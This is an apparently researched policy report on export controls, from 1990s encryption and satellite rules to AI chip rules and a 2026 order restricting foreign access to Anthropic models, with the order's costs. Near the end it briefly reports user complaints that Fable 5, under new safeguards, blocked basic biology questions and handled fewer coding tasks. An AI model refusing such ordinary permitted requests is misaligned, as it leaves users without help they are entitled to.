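The encryption controls also left many web servers less secure, even 15 years after the controls ended. To comply with them, developers of web software in the 1990s had added deliberately weak "export-grade" encryption options, which many servers still accepted in 2015. That year, researchers announced two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that let someone positioned between a browser and a website force the connection to use this weak encryption.

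In Logjam, the attacker changes the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The server replies with numbers too small to be secure, and the browser accepts them because the server's signature doesn't cover the type of encryption the server has chosen. The attacker can then calculate the key and read or alter everything the two sides send. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2019), Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues report that after a week of computing for each of the two most common weak settings, they could typically break a connection in 70 seconds. They found that 8.4% of the secure websites among the million most popular domains were vulnerable.

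FREAK affected more servers than Logjam. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) found that 36.7% of web servers with browser-trusted certificates were at risk on the day FREAK was announced, and 6.5% were soon afterwards. The vulnerable sites included those of the US Senate and the NSA. Threatpost thought only advanced attackers were likely to use Logjam, since they would need computing power and a position on the network. Even so, by 2015 a university research group could break the weak keys meant for the NSA alone to break.

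This harm doesn't apply directly to withholding a hosted model, because that leaves no weakened copies behind. It would apply if officials made developers sell foreigners a version that was worse at finding software flaws, because foreign maintainers would then release software with more flaws, which Americans would install.

### Hacking tools

The Wassenaar countries agreed in December 2013 to control tools for "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences to take data or run commands. They wanted to keep commercial spyware from repressive governments. Researchers had found products from two European companies, Gamma and Hacking Team, used to target activists in countries such as Bahrain and Morocco.

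The members controlled the systems that create, deliver or send commands to intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They didn't control the software itself, because then anyone who crossed a border with an infected laptop might have been exporting it.

Defenders objected most to the control on technology. A researcher who reports a flaw often sends the maintainer a working exploit and an explanation of it. That explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software. If the maintainer was abroad, or a foreign colleague was helping, the researcher might need a licence before reporting the flaw, and attackers could use it in the meantime.

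The Commerce Department proposed its version in May 2015, which would have required licences for exports to every country except Canada. It received more than 260 comments, many of them hostile, and promised to start again. In September, HP withdrew from a Tokyo contest where researchers demonstrate security flaws so that manufacturers can fix them, because it was worried about how Japan's version of the controls would apply.

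In December 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted technology that people exchange to report vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. Katie Moussouris, who later criticised the June order, helped negotiate the change as part of the American delegation. The United States put the controls into force only in 2022, with an exception that allows most exports of cybersecurity tools without a licence but sets tighter rules for certain governments.

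The controls had little effect on spyware. Hacking Team sold its products under a broad Italian export licence until Italy revoked it in 2016. Israel, which isn't a Wassenaar member but largely follows its lists, approved exports by NSO Group, the maker of the phone spyware Pegasus. The controls did allow German prosecutors to charge four former managers of FinFisher, a spyware business connected with Gamma, in 2023 with supplying Turkey without a licence. The United States influenced NSO more directly in 2021, when it blacklisted the company and cut it off from American suppliers.

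Of the earlier controls, this one is closest in subject to the 2026 limits, and it shows how easily a rule against attack tools can restrict repairs. An order restricting a model could follow the 2017 exemption and expressly allow foreign maintainers to receive the model's findings, and perhaps to use the model on their own code, without a separate licence for each exchange. The Wassenaar members took four years to agree on their exemption, but a government writing its own order could include one from the start.

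### Satellites

In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed seconds after launch. The American companies Loral and Hughes had helped investigate Chinese launch failures, and a congressional committee concluded that they had given China knowledge useful for missiles. Congress moved commercial satellites and their parts from the Commerce Department's list to the munitions list, effective March 1999.

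The new rules applied to sales everywhere. The owner of a French satellite with one controlled American part needed American permission to send it abroad for launch or sell it. American makers often needed approval even to discuss technical details with a foreign customer. A buyer could avoid uncertainty about American approval by choosing a satellite without American parts.

Alcatel, a French company whose satellite business later became part of Thales Alenia Space, offered satellites advertised as free of American parts. China launched two of them, Apstar 6 in 2005 and Chinasat 6B in 2007, which restored some of the Chinese launch business that Congress had meant to restrict. American investigators later found that some of the electronics in these satellites had come from an American supplier without the right licences.

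American companies' share of world satellite exports fell from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005, according to the Aerospace Industries Association, their trade group. Critics of the controls quote this figure most, but it overstates the controls' effect. The comparison starts four years before the law changed, during a boom when American companies were building large satellite networks. Demand then collapsed when telecommunications companies ran into financial trouble. A weak euro also made European satellites cheaper for several years, and European governments supported their own manufacturers.

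In official surveys, companies reported the sales they had lost to the controls. A 2007 survey by the Air Force and the Commerce Department put the losses at nearly $600 million a year between 2003 and 2006. A larger Commerce survey in 2014 estimated $1 billion to $2 billion over the four years to 2012, or $250 million to $500 million a year. Companies may exaggerate such losses, but these figures are more useful than the fall in market share because they are meant to separate the effect of the controls from other causes.

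The controls largely ended American companies' involvement in Chinese launches and kept most satellites with American parts off Chinese rockets. China's space programme continued without American help and put its first astronaut into orbit in 2003. Nobody can say how much faster it would have gone with that help. The drawback was that the controls also covered sales to countries such as France, which Congress could have left out while still barring help to China.

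The 2014 reform came close to doing this. After Congress restored the president's power to decide, the government moved most commercial satellites back to the Commerce list but kept the ban on exports to China. By then European manufacturers had had 15 years to win customers. American companies have since regained their dominance in space, but SpaceX's cheap rockets and Starlink network probably explain much more of that than the reform does.

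### Chips and model weights

In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It wanted to limit the computing power available to Chinese developers, particularly for military uses. The rule controlled chips above certain levels of performance, and Nvidia, the leading maker, soon designed versions for China that fell just below those levels. Commerce restricted those versions too in October 2023, but DeepSeek kept the ones it already had. It reported training its V3 model, which impressed American developers at the end of 2024, on 2,048 of them.

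Policy then changed direction several times. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, another chip Nvidia had designed for China, and in July it said it would allow them again. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) went further, replacing a presumption that officials would refuse licences for the more powerful H200 with case-by-case review. In November Nvidia said it would no longer ship its licensed chips of that generation to China, as Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) reported.

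#### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It required licences for advanced chips worldwide and divided countries into tiers, with the easiest terms for about 18 close allies. It also introduced the first American control specifically on model weights. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, this control covered only closed models. Requiring a licence for each export would make little sense for weights that anyone can download.

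Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Chip companies and several allied governments protested against it. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The rule therefore provides no evidence on whether a licence for model weights would work, but it shows that a worldwide system of tiers can provoke enough opposition to be dropped before most of it has to be followed.

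Commerce took another 18 months to remove the rule from its regulations. The control on weights was still formally in the regulations when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June 2026, though he cited other powers. It would have helped him little because it covered only the transfer of weights.

#### The rule on foreign data centres

A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally completed the withdrawal. Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced chips had been renting them in data centres abroad. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplied computing power to Chinese companies from Southeast Asia. Investigators also suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) cites press reports that put Megaspeed's deals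 with Nvidia at $12 billion.

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires a licence to export advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. A data centre that later takes on such customers also needs a licence. Shops and social networks can still rent computing power for their recommendation systems. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where officials see a high risk of diversion, but exempts American-owned companies there if they meet reporting conditions.

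"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits it uses for each number. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip released in 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, which stops an operator from avoiding the threshold by splitting a large customer's computing between several buildings.

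The rule avoids the legal question that made the June order doubtful. Commerce didn't have to decide whether renting computing power is an export, because the licence requirement applies to the chips, which had to cross a border to reach the data centre. Officials can't use the same method against foreign customers of a model that runs in Virginia.

The rule also weakens the argument that public rules are too slow. Commerce released a 132-page text and put it into force three days later, with 60 days for comments afterwards. A company can read the threshold, work out whether it applies, and object. But the drafting may have taken months, and officials had known about the gap for years, whereas in June they thought they had hours to act.

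It is too early for results. Data centres that already serve the restricted customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

#### Chinese progress and American revenue

The chip controls have clearly made computing power scarcer in China. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, could produce at most 200,000 of them that year. Nvidia was selling millions. Chinese companies' interest in smuggled chips and rented foreign data centres also suggests a shortage, since they would have less reason to take those risks if good enough domestic chips were easy to get.

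Yet despite a shortage of chips, the best Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones, as UK AISI's hacking tests showed. Chinese developers have used their computing power efficiently, trained partly on chips they bought before the rules tightened, and learned from American models' answers. Without the controls, they might have been level or ahead. The controls may limit how many people and agents can use a Chinese model at once more than they limit how good the model is.

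American chip companies lost sales. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge after the H20 ban of April 2025. In 2024, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York who studied American export controls on Chinese companies more broadly found that the share prices of affected American suppliers fell by about 2.5%. These suppliers lost Chinese customers and generally didn't find new ones elsewhere.

Nvidia has nonetheless kept growing, reporting revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, against $57.0 billion a year earlier. The Straits Times' *Nvidia delivers strong results as investors weigh post-Huang future* (2026) adds that the company expected about $130 billion in the next quarter without any sales of data-centre chips to China. These figures show that Nvidia could afford the controls, though the controls may still have cost it money. While demand exceeds supply, Nvidia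 can sell American customers the chips it might have sold to Chinese ones. It would lose more if the boom ended and Chinese buyers had become used to Huawei's chips.

### China's control on recommendation algorithms

China has also used export controls to keep an AI system at home. In August 2020, two weeks after Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, the Chinese government revised its list of technologies that need an export licence. The additions included technology for making personalised content recommendations based on users' data. TikTok depends on such an algorithm, so ByteDance could no longer include it in a sale without Beijing's permission. The official reason was national economic security, but the timing suggests China wanted a say in the deal.

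Negotiations over TikTok continued for more than five years. When a new American-led venture took over TikTok's American business in January 2026, ByteDance licensed the algorithm to it instead of selling it. The venture committed to retraining the algorithm on American users' data. The harm that the export control did to ByteDance is hard to separate from the harm done by the American campaign against the company, though uncertainty about the algorithm surely made the business harder to sell.

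China succeeded because it wanted to control one company's algorithm and had power over that company. It couldn't have kept the underlying ability from Americans, since Meta and Google had built their own short-video feeds during the negotiations.

### Which features carry over to a hosted model

Controls worked best where few others could supply the product, it was hard to copy, and allies cooperated. The table compares the five cases on these features.

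| Control | Other suppliers | Allied agreement | Ease of copying | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Hundreds of foreign products by 1999 | Weak, then collapsed | Very easy | Long delay, then failure once businesses needed it |
| Hacking tools | Companies in several countries | A common list, with uneven licensing | Fairly easy for experts | Little effect on spyware; obstacles for defenders |
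| Satellites | European manufacturers | Europeans sold alternatives | Hard, but Europe already had the skills | Less American help to China; lost American sales |
| Advanced chips | Very few | Japan and the Netherlands restricted chipmaking equipment | Very hard | Scarce computing power in China; models still close behind |
| ByteDance's algorithm | None for that algorithm; several for similar ones | Not needed | Hard to copy exactly, easier to imitate | China kept a say in the sale |

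A hosted model has unusually few suppliers at first. In the spring of 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI had models close to Mythos Preview's level at hacking, and the government could reach both with a letter or a phone call. It never had that much leverage over encryption. But the leverage lasts only until a foreign developer publishes a similar model, as Moonshot did in November. After that, limiting the American model does little good, just as the 40-bit limit on encryption did little good once foreign companies were selling 128-bit products.

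A limit on foreign access can keep a particular model in the country for much longer than it can keep the model's abilities scarce. The weights, like ByteDance's algorithm, are hard to copy as long as the developer guards them, but other developers can reproduce the model's abilities far more easily. Moonshot took a few months to match a frontier model at many hacking tasks. The most advanced chips are harder to reproduce because making them requires machines that only one Dutch company sells, and China has been trying to replace those machines for years.

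Allied agreement matters less than usual in the first weeks, because no ally sells an equal model that customers could buy instead. It matters more if the limit lasts or officials keep imposing new ones, because the United States needs allies' help with the chip controls and needs allied customers to wait rather than switch suppliers. Satellite buyers tired of American licences had to order a European satellite and wait years for it, but a company that uses a hosted model can often switch to another by changing a few lines of code. It may then need to retest its products.

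The earlier controls also did unnecessary damage when they covered much more than the danger that prompted them. Controls prompted by worry about Chinese rockets made it harder to sell satellites to France, and those prompted by worry about spyware made it harder to report software flaws. The June order had the same defect, because it covered every foreigner out of worry about hostile spies. The November rule on data centres is narrower. It applies according to where a customer has its headquarters and how much computing power it uses, not the nationality of its engineers.

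## Do temporary limits end on time?

Supporters of the 2026 limits present them as temporary. Officials also called many earlier American limits temporary or promised to review them. One limit in the table ended about six years early, and another is still in force more than ten years after its planned end.

| Limit | Planned end | Actual end | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded GPS signals for civilians | By 2006 | May 2000 | The first yearly review |
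| Munitions list wording on intelligence software | December 2015 | None yet; extended again in August 2026 | No permanent wording has replaced it |
| Control on software for analysing satellite images | January 2021 | January 2023 at the earliest | Officials renewed it while they waited for other countries |
| 39 conditions on satellite imagery licences | July 2023 | July 2023 | The Defense Department made no good case for keeping them |
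| Ukraine's access to American satellite images | None | Within about a week, in March 2025 | Ukraine accepted an American ceasefire proposal |
| Satellite images of the 2026 Iran war | End of the conflict | Partly lifted from July; some limits left in November | Tensions eased |
| June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | None made public | 18 days | Anthropic made security commitments |

The two limits that ended fastest had no planned end at all, so a limit can be short without being predictable.

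### A category meant to last a year

The Commerce Department has a holding category, 0Y521, for new technologies that it wants to control before it has decided where they belong on its main list. The Y stands for a letter that shows the kind of item, such as D for software. Mayer Brown suggested this category as a public alternative to the June letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2012) created the category and requires a licence to export items in it to any country except Canada.

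An export control in the 0Y521 series lasts one year. Commerce can extend it twice, by a year each time, if the United States has asked the relevant international group to adopt the same control. After three years, the control can continue only if the under secretary who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security determines that this is in the national security or foreign policy interest of the United States. If nobody acts, the item drops to the lowest level of control, at which most exports need no licence. Commerce has to publish every extension, according to the bureau's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022).

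In January 2020 Commerce used the category for a type of software that analyses satellite images. The user marks examples of an object, such as a vehicle or a house, and the software trains a neural network to find more of them. The control covered only programs with four listed features, so a company could tell from the text whether it needed a licence. *U.S. Adopts Strict Controls for Export of Certain Geo-Spatial Imagery Software Technology* (Braverman and Wong, 2020) points out that some of the software also had uses in self-driving vehicles.

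Commerce renewed the control in January 2021 because the Wassenaar Arrangement had not formally met during the pandemic and so could not consider the American proposal. It renewed the control again in January 2022, until 6 January 2023, because members had too little time to discuss the proposal in 2021. Neither reason concerned whether the software was still dangerous or whether foreign companies had started selling something similar. Commerce called the 2022 extension "merely technical" in its notice and did not ask for comments.

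What happened after January 2023 is less clear. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* shows that Commerce updated its list of 0Y521 items on 6 January 2025, the fifth anniversary of the software control. This suggests that officials were still renewing the control. If so, it had lasted at least five years despite an initial term of one, and the under secretary must have approved extending it.

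The State Department has kept a temporary measure going for much longer. In 2014 it rewrote part of the munitions list, then realised that exporters might read the new wording as leaving out some software for analysing intelligence. In 2015 it added temporary wording, which it expected to need for about six months. It extended that wording again in August 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). The software may well deserve the control, but an extension takes only one short notice, so officials have had little reason to draft permanent wording and get agencies to agree on it.

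### Degraded GPS and Europe's answer

For most of the 1990s, the American military, which runs GPS, added errors to the signal that civilians received so that enemies could not use the system's full accuracy to aim weapons. Lopez reported in the aviation magazine Flight International that civilian users could find their position to within about 100 metres, compared with 10 metres or better without the errors.

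In March 1996 President Clinton announced that he intended to end the deliberate degrading of the civilian GPS signal by 2006. His directive also required a yearly report, starting in 2000, on whether the country still needed the practice. The secretary of defense had to prepare the report with other departments, including Transportation and Commerce, according to the government's *GPS SA Event Talking Points*. Those two departments dealt with the airlines, shippers and companies that wanted a better signal.

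Clinton stopped the degradation of civilian GPS signals after the first report, at midnight on 1 May 2000. The government's *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability* reports a horizontal error of only 2.8 metres at one receiver over the first few hours.

The yearly review probably mattered less than the military's discovery of a substitute. The military had shown that it could deny GPS signals in a particular region, and Lopez noted that it kept White House approval to bring back the degradation regionally. The errors also gave less and less protection, because the US Coast Guard and private companies were broadcasting corrections that removed most of them. During the Gulf War, the military had switched the degradation off for a time because many of its own troops were carrying civilian receivers.

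After ending the practice in 2000, the government could still restart it. In 2007 it decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the feature. According to the government's page on *Selective Availability*, this made the 2000 decision permanent and removed a source of uncertainty for civilian users. For the seven years in between, those users had full accuracy, but only a policy guaranteed it. Foreign customers of Anthropic have been in a similar position since 30 June 2026.

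The European Union started planning its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, in 1999, partly because it did not want to depend on signals that a foreign military could degrade or switch off. The more accurate GPS signal in 2000 resolved only part of Europe's complaint, because the United States still controlled the system. EU ministers approved Galileo's development in March 2002, almost two years after the signal improved, and it began offering services in 2016. Europe also wanted the contracts and the technical skills, so it might have built Galileo even if the United States had never degraded GPS.

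### Satellite images, by rule and by request

American companies need a government licence to operate satellites that photograph the Earth. In 2020 the government adopted new licensing rules that sorted satellites by how unusual their abilities were. If a satellite had abilities that no competitor offered, the government could impose temporary conditions, such as limits on what the company could photograph or sell, but normally for no more than three years. Only the secretary of defense or the secretary of state could ask for longer, and had to do so personally and give reasons.

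The three years were meant to give the government "time to develop mitigations", according to Spatial Source's *NOAA removes restrictive EO licence conditions*. Agencies could use the time to learn how to hide or protect whatever the new satellites would be able to see. After that, protecting secrets was mainly the government's job, and the companies could sell what their satellites could produce.

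The first set of 39 conditions expired on 19 July 2023, making it the only limit in the table that ended on schedule. According to Breaking Defense (2023), the Defense Department had not made a compelling case that it still needed the conditions. Outsiders can't judge how much the companies gained, because the government wrote separate conditions for each company and did not publish a detailed list.

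The rules did not cover what the government could do as a customer. In March 2025, after a public quarrel between Presidents Trump and Zelensky, the United States suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images that it had been supplying through a government programme. Officials gave no end date. They restored access within about a week, once Ukraine had accepted an American proposal for a ceasefire.

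The rules did not stop informal requests either. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the American company Planet Labs began to delay its images of the region so that Iran could not use them to choose targets. In March it lengthened the delay from 96 hours to two weeks and widened the area to include all of Iran, according to Payload's *Planet Labs Extends Middle East Space Imagery Restrictions*. On 4 April it told customers that it would indefinitely withhold new images and those taken since 9 March, which it expected to do until the conflict ended, according to *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (Shakil, 2026).

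Planet told customers by email that the government had asked all providers to withhold images "voluntarily", according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Vantor, a competitor, told Reuters that it was applying its own long-standing policy and that the government had not contacted it. The companies had good reason to cooperate in any case, since the government is their largest customer.

Planet began to reopen its archive in early July, when it restored about 250,000 images (Israel National News, *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran*, 2026). Some limits lasted longer. In October the image reseller Apollo Mapping told customers that the no-go zones had shrunk significantly in recent weeks, and offered to check whether it could now deliver images of particular places (*Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options*). In November the analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist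 Zach Toombs wrote in the New York Times that Planet had still restored only part of its coverage. They also complained that the limits had spread to places such as Gaza and southern Lebanon, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026). Abdel-Ghani adds that some of these areas had no official American military presence (*US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes*, 2026).

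Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the government's Office of Space Commerce, doubted the blackout worked, saying that Chinese and other competitors had quickly offered images of the same places. If he is right, Iran could still get pictures while journalists and aid organisations lost theirs. The government's fear for its troops was reasonable, particularly in the first weeks. But the longer the limit lasted, the more time Iran had to find another supplier.

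The contrast with 2023 suggests that a law with expiry dates may not solve the problem. The 2020 rules worked as written, and 39 formal conditions lapsed. In 2023, officials got a much broader restriction by asking for it, and no time limit applied because the request involved no licence condition.

### Designs for ending a limit

A limit with a fixed end date ends unless someone acts to keep it, which is probably why the imagery conditions ended on time. Customers also know the longest they will have to wait. But officials have to choose the date before they know how long repairs will take, and cautious officials will choose a late one.

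The progress of rival models suggests an upper bound on how long a limit should last. Open-weight models have recently matched the hacking skills of closed ones after roughly four to seven months. A one-year control under 0Y521 would therefore lose most of its usefulness before its first renewal. A limit of at most three or four months seems easier to defend, or a shorter one if the main worry is the Chinese state, which may get a Chinese model before the public does.

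Renewals that require new reasons let officials extend a limit that was set to end too early. How well they work depends on what officials have to show and who has to show it. Officials could renew the limit on satellite image software just because a committee abroad had not finished its discussions. The imagery rules required more, because a cabinet secretary had to personally justify a longer term, and busy secretaries don't do that for minor conditions. The FRONTIER Act, one of the bills before Congress, combines a 90-day limit on each order with a new finding for each renewal.

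If a limit is meant to protect home infrastructure first by giving American operators time to patch, a measurable condition suits it better than a date. The limit should end when those operators have patched, although some never will.

In the earlier illustrative example, operators patch half of the remaining systems every 43 days. If 9% of systems never get the patch and the rest are patched at that rate, the share patched after *t* days is 0.91 × (1 − 2<sup>−t/43</sup>).

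| Condition for lifting the limit | Days after the patch appears |
|---|---|
| 80% of systems patched | About 131 |
| 90% of systems patched | About 280 |
| 95% of systems patched | Never |

A small change in the target therefore determines whether the limit lasts four months, nine months or forever. A bank in Lyon could wait indefinitely for the slowest hospitals in Ohio to patch their systems. Officials would also need data that nobody has published for industrial systems, and they would be judging their own progress. A patching condition also needs a final date, so that bad data or a few slow operators can't keep the limit in place.

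Officials could instead promise to lift a limit once a model of similar hacking ability is available elsewhere, since from then on the limit mostly keeps honest users out. This condition would be easier to check because UK AISI and CAISI already run the necessary tests. By this standard, a limit on Mythos 5 would have ended in November at the latest, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, although officials could argue that Mythos 5 was still better at writing exploits.

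The June order set no end date, review or public condition, yet it ended sooner than almost any fixed date would have required. Closing a product with hundreds of millions of users creates strong pressure to reopen it, much more than a limit that affects only a few hundred foreign organisations. Some foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos 5 after the order ended.

An end date would have changed the negotiations more than how long the limit lasted. If the order had been due to expire after 30 days, Anthropic could have waited instead of accepting the government's terms. Without a date, it had to find out what officials wanted and agree to enough of it to get the order lifted. Ukraine was in the same position in March 2025. Officials who want concessions therefore have a reason not to set an end date, even when they expect the limit to be short.

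The September request concerning UK AISI did set a condition that American agencies finish their own review first. Only those agencies could tell when they had finished, and nothing required them to finish quickly.

### When each new model starts a new limit

Even if every limit ended on time, foreign organisations could still be under one much of the time. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, Mythos 5 in June, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November, an average of one every 72 days. At that pace, a 30-day limit on each new version would leave foreign organisations without the newest one about 42% of the time. Under a 90-day limit, they would never have the newest version, because the next one would come out before the limit ended.

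Supporters can reply that each limit addresses a separate risk. A better model finds flaws that the previous one missed, and defenders need time to fix those too, so having limited the first four models doesn't remove the reason to limit the fifth. Foreigners would also keep getting the older versions, and a Japanese bank that is always one version behind still has a far better tool than it had a year earlier.

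This reply is good when a new model is much more capable than the last, but weaker when the improvement is small. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, so a head start for defenders made sense. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 was at most somewhat stronger than Mythos Preview, which foreign partners could already use. A second limit on roughly the same ability would have had little new risk to justify it.

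Executive Order 14409 does not clearly separate the two situations. If the NSA keeps its classified threshold unchanged, every later frontier model will exceed it, whether or not the model adds any new danger. The NSA may raise the threshold as models improve, but outsiders could not tell.

The 2020 imagery rules handled this better, because they reserved the strictest conditions for abilities that no competitor offered. A similar rule for AI would allow a new limit only if tests showed that a model could do something dangerous that models already available abroad could not. Since November, a new American model would have had to exceed at least the dangerous abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, before the government could limit it.

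## What the 2026 limits cost developers and their customers

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published how much the 2026 limits cost it. Some financial evidence came out in the autumn, when Anthropic first sold shares to the public. Lawyers, forecasters and users have described other effects, mostly of the June order.

### Anthropic's sales and valuation

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 three days after it went on public sale. Few customers could have come to depend on it by then, and the older models that had earned nearly all of Anthropic's revenue stayed available.

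Anthropic's run rate, a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year, rose by more than a third between May and July. It was $47 billion in May, according to Sureka's *Anthropic expands Mythos-class model access with Claude Fable 5*, and above $65 billion by July, according to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*. Neither figure is audited, but a rise this large makes it unlikely that customers left in large numbers.

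At those run rates, Anthropic's total revenue over the order's 18 days would have been between $2.3 billion and $3.2 billion. If Fable 5 would have added 5% to that, after allowing for customers who paid for Claude Opus 4.8 instead, the order cost the company between about $115 million and $160 million in sales. The 5% is a guess, and the estimated loss scales with it.

Growth slowed in the next quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI writer Mowshowitz (2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, which he considers poor by Anthropic's standards. He blames Fable's data retention rules, a run of unpopular Opus models and strong competition from OpenAI's Astra, but doesn't mention the order. The shutdown fell entirely in the second quarter, so it could have hurt third-quarter sales only indirectly, by making customers wary or by leaving Fable 5 with stricter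 safeguards.

The forecasting company FutureSearch ran the same forecasts before and after the order to estimate the order's effect on Anthropic's value. The table shows results from FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026).

| Forecast | Before the order | On 18 June, during the order | After the order ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue rate in May 2027 | $93 billion | $93 billion | Not rerun |
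| Chance of a stock market listing before 21 May 2027 | About 88% | About 78% | Not stated |
| Market value 90 days after listing, middle estimate | $1.05 trillion | $1.09 trillion | About $1.1 trillion |
| Market value 90 days after listing, low estimate | $750 billion | $627 billion | About $720 billion |

The order mainly worsened the bad outcomes in FutureSearch's forecast. FutureSearch attributes the small rise in its middle estimate to SpaceX's successful listing, which raised expectations for other very large technology companies. It kept its revenue forecast unchanged because Anthropic's fastest-growing product, the coding tool Claude Code, ran on models that the order didn't cover.

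Anthropic priced its shares above the expected range on 18 November, at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). In May, investors had valued it at $965 billion. Investors knew about the June order when they bought the shares, but nobody can say what the price would have been without it.

Anthropic described the June shutdown in its prospectus, warned that similar actions could follow and mentioned possible "significant reputational harm", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It also warned of "material revenue losses", but from a separate dispute. In February the president told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous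 weapons.

Government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). The company therefore has much more to lose if the government cuts off everyone else's access to a product than if the government stops buying.

### Staff, personal data and safeguards

From 12 June Anthropic could not let its foreign staff use either model, although their American colleagues could lawfully continue. For Mythos 5 this restriction lasted two weeks, until Lutnick exempted the company's employees. Anthropic depends heavily on its own models. It wrote in its prospectus that they produce "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's risk factors include human extinction*). An Indian engineer in San Francisco would have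 had to work with an older model than the American at the next desk. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how many employees this affected or how much work they lost.

There is even less evidence on hiring. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors its political positions might lead officials to treat its staff worse in visa decisions. This warning is about possible retaliation and doesn't show that the June order drove anyone away. No published figures show foreign researchers leaving Anthropic or OpenAI, or refusing jobs there, because of the limits. Any such effect would probably take longer to appear. A researcher in Toronto considering a move to California has little reason to care about two lost weeks in June, but she may worry that a future order could lock her out of her own team's model.

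According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic also changed its privacy policy so it could collect data on users' citizenship and nationality, presumably to comply with the order. Every user whose data the company collects loses some privacy, and the change could outlast the order by years. But it would also make another order less damaging to Americans, because a company that knows its users' nationalities doesn't have to switch a model off for everyone.

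Users noticed the stricter safeguards within days of Fable 5's return. Some complained that the model blocked basic biology questions and handled fewer coding tasks, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The new classifier probably explains the coding complaints, but Fable 5 had safeguards on biology from the start.

Anthropic also took on continuing work. Besides the staff and computing power it promised the government, it said it was setting up round-the-clock monitoring of jailbreak reports. It hasn't said how much any of this costs. Computing power was scarce enough that subscribers could at first use only half their weekly allowance on Fable 5, so government testing probably left less for other uses. Some of the spending would have happened anyway, since the company had already been working with federal testers for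 nearly two years.

### OpenAI's delay

The public waited at most five weeks for GPT-5.6 after the limited preview of 26 June. The government caused only part of that wait, because OpenAI had expected to stagger the launch anyway. Sam Altman complained mildly in public, saying, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal" (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

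A delay does less harm to customers than a shutdown, because nobody has yet built anything on the missing product. OpenAI's customers could keep using GPT-5.5. The cost to OpenAI depends on how quickly models go out of date. If a model is a company's newest for about ten weeks, which was the average gap between Anthropic's Mythos models, a four-week delay takes up 40% of that time unless the next model is delayed too. OpenAI has published no estimate of lost sales. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled in the third quarter relative to OpenAI, which suggests the delay did OpenAI no serious commercial damage.

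Anthropic and OpenAI have both released several more models since the June order, including very capable ones for security work. In *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, Roytburg (2026) reports that the cloud computing analyst David Linthicum predicted a "chilling effect" on research and thought OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions in revenue. A strong chilling effect should have produced a visible gap in releases by now, though outsiders cannot count the features the companies left out or the launches they postponed to avoid trouble.

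### Customers who lost a tool

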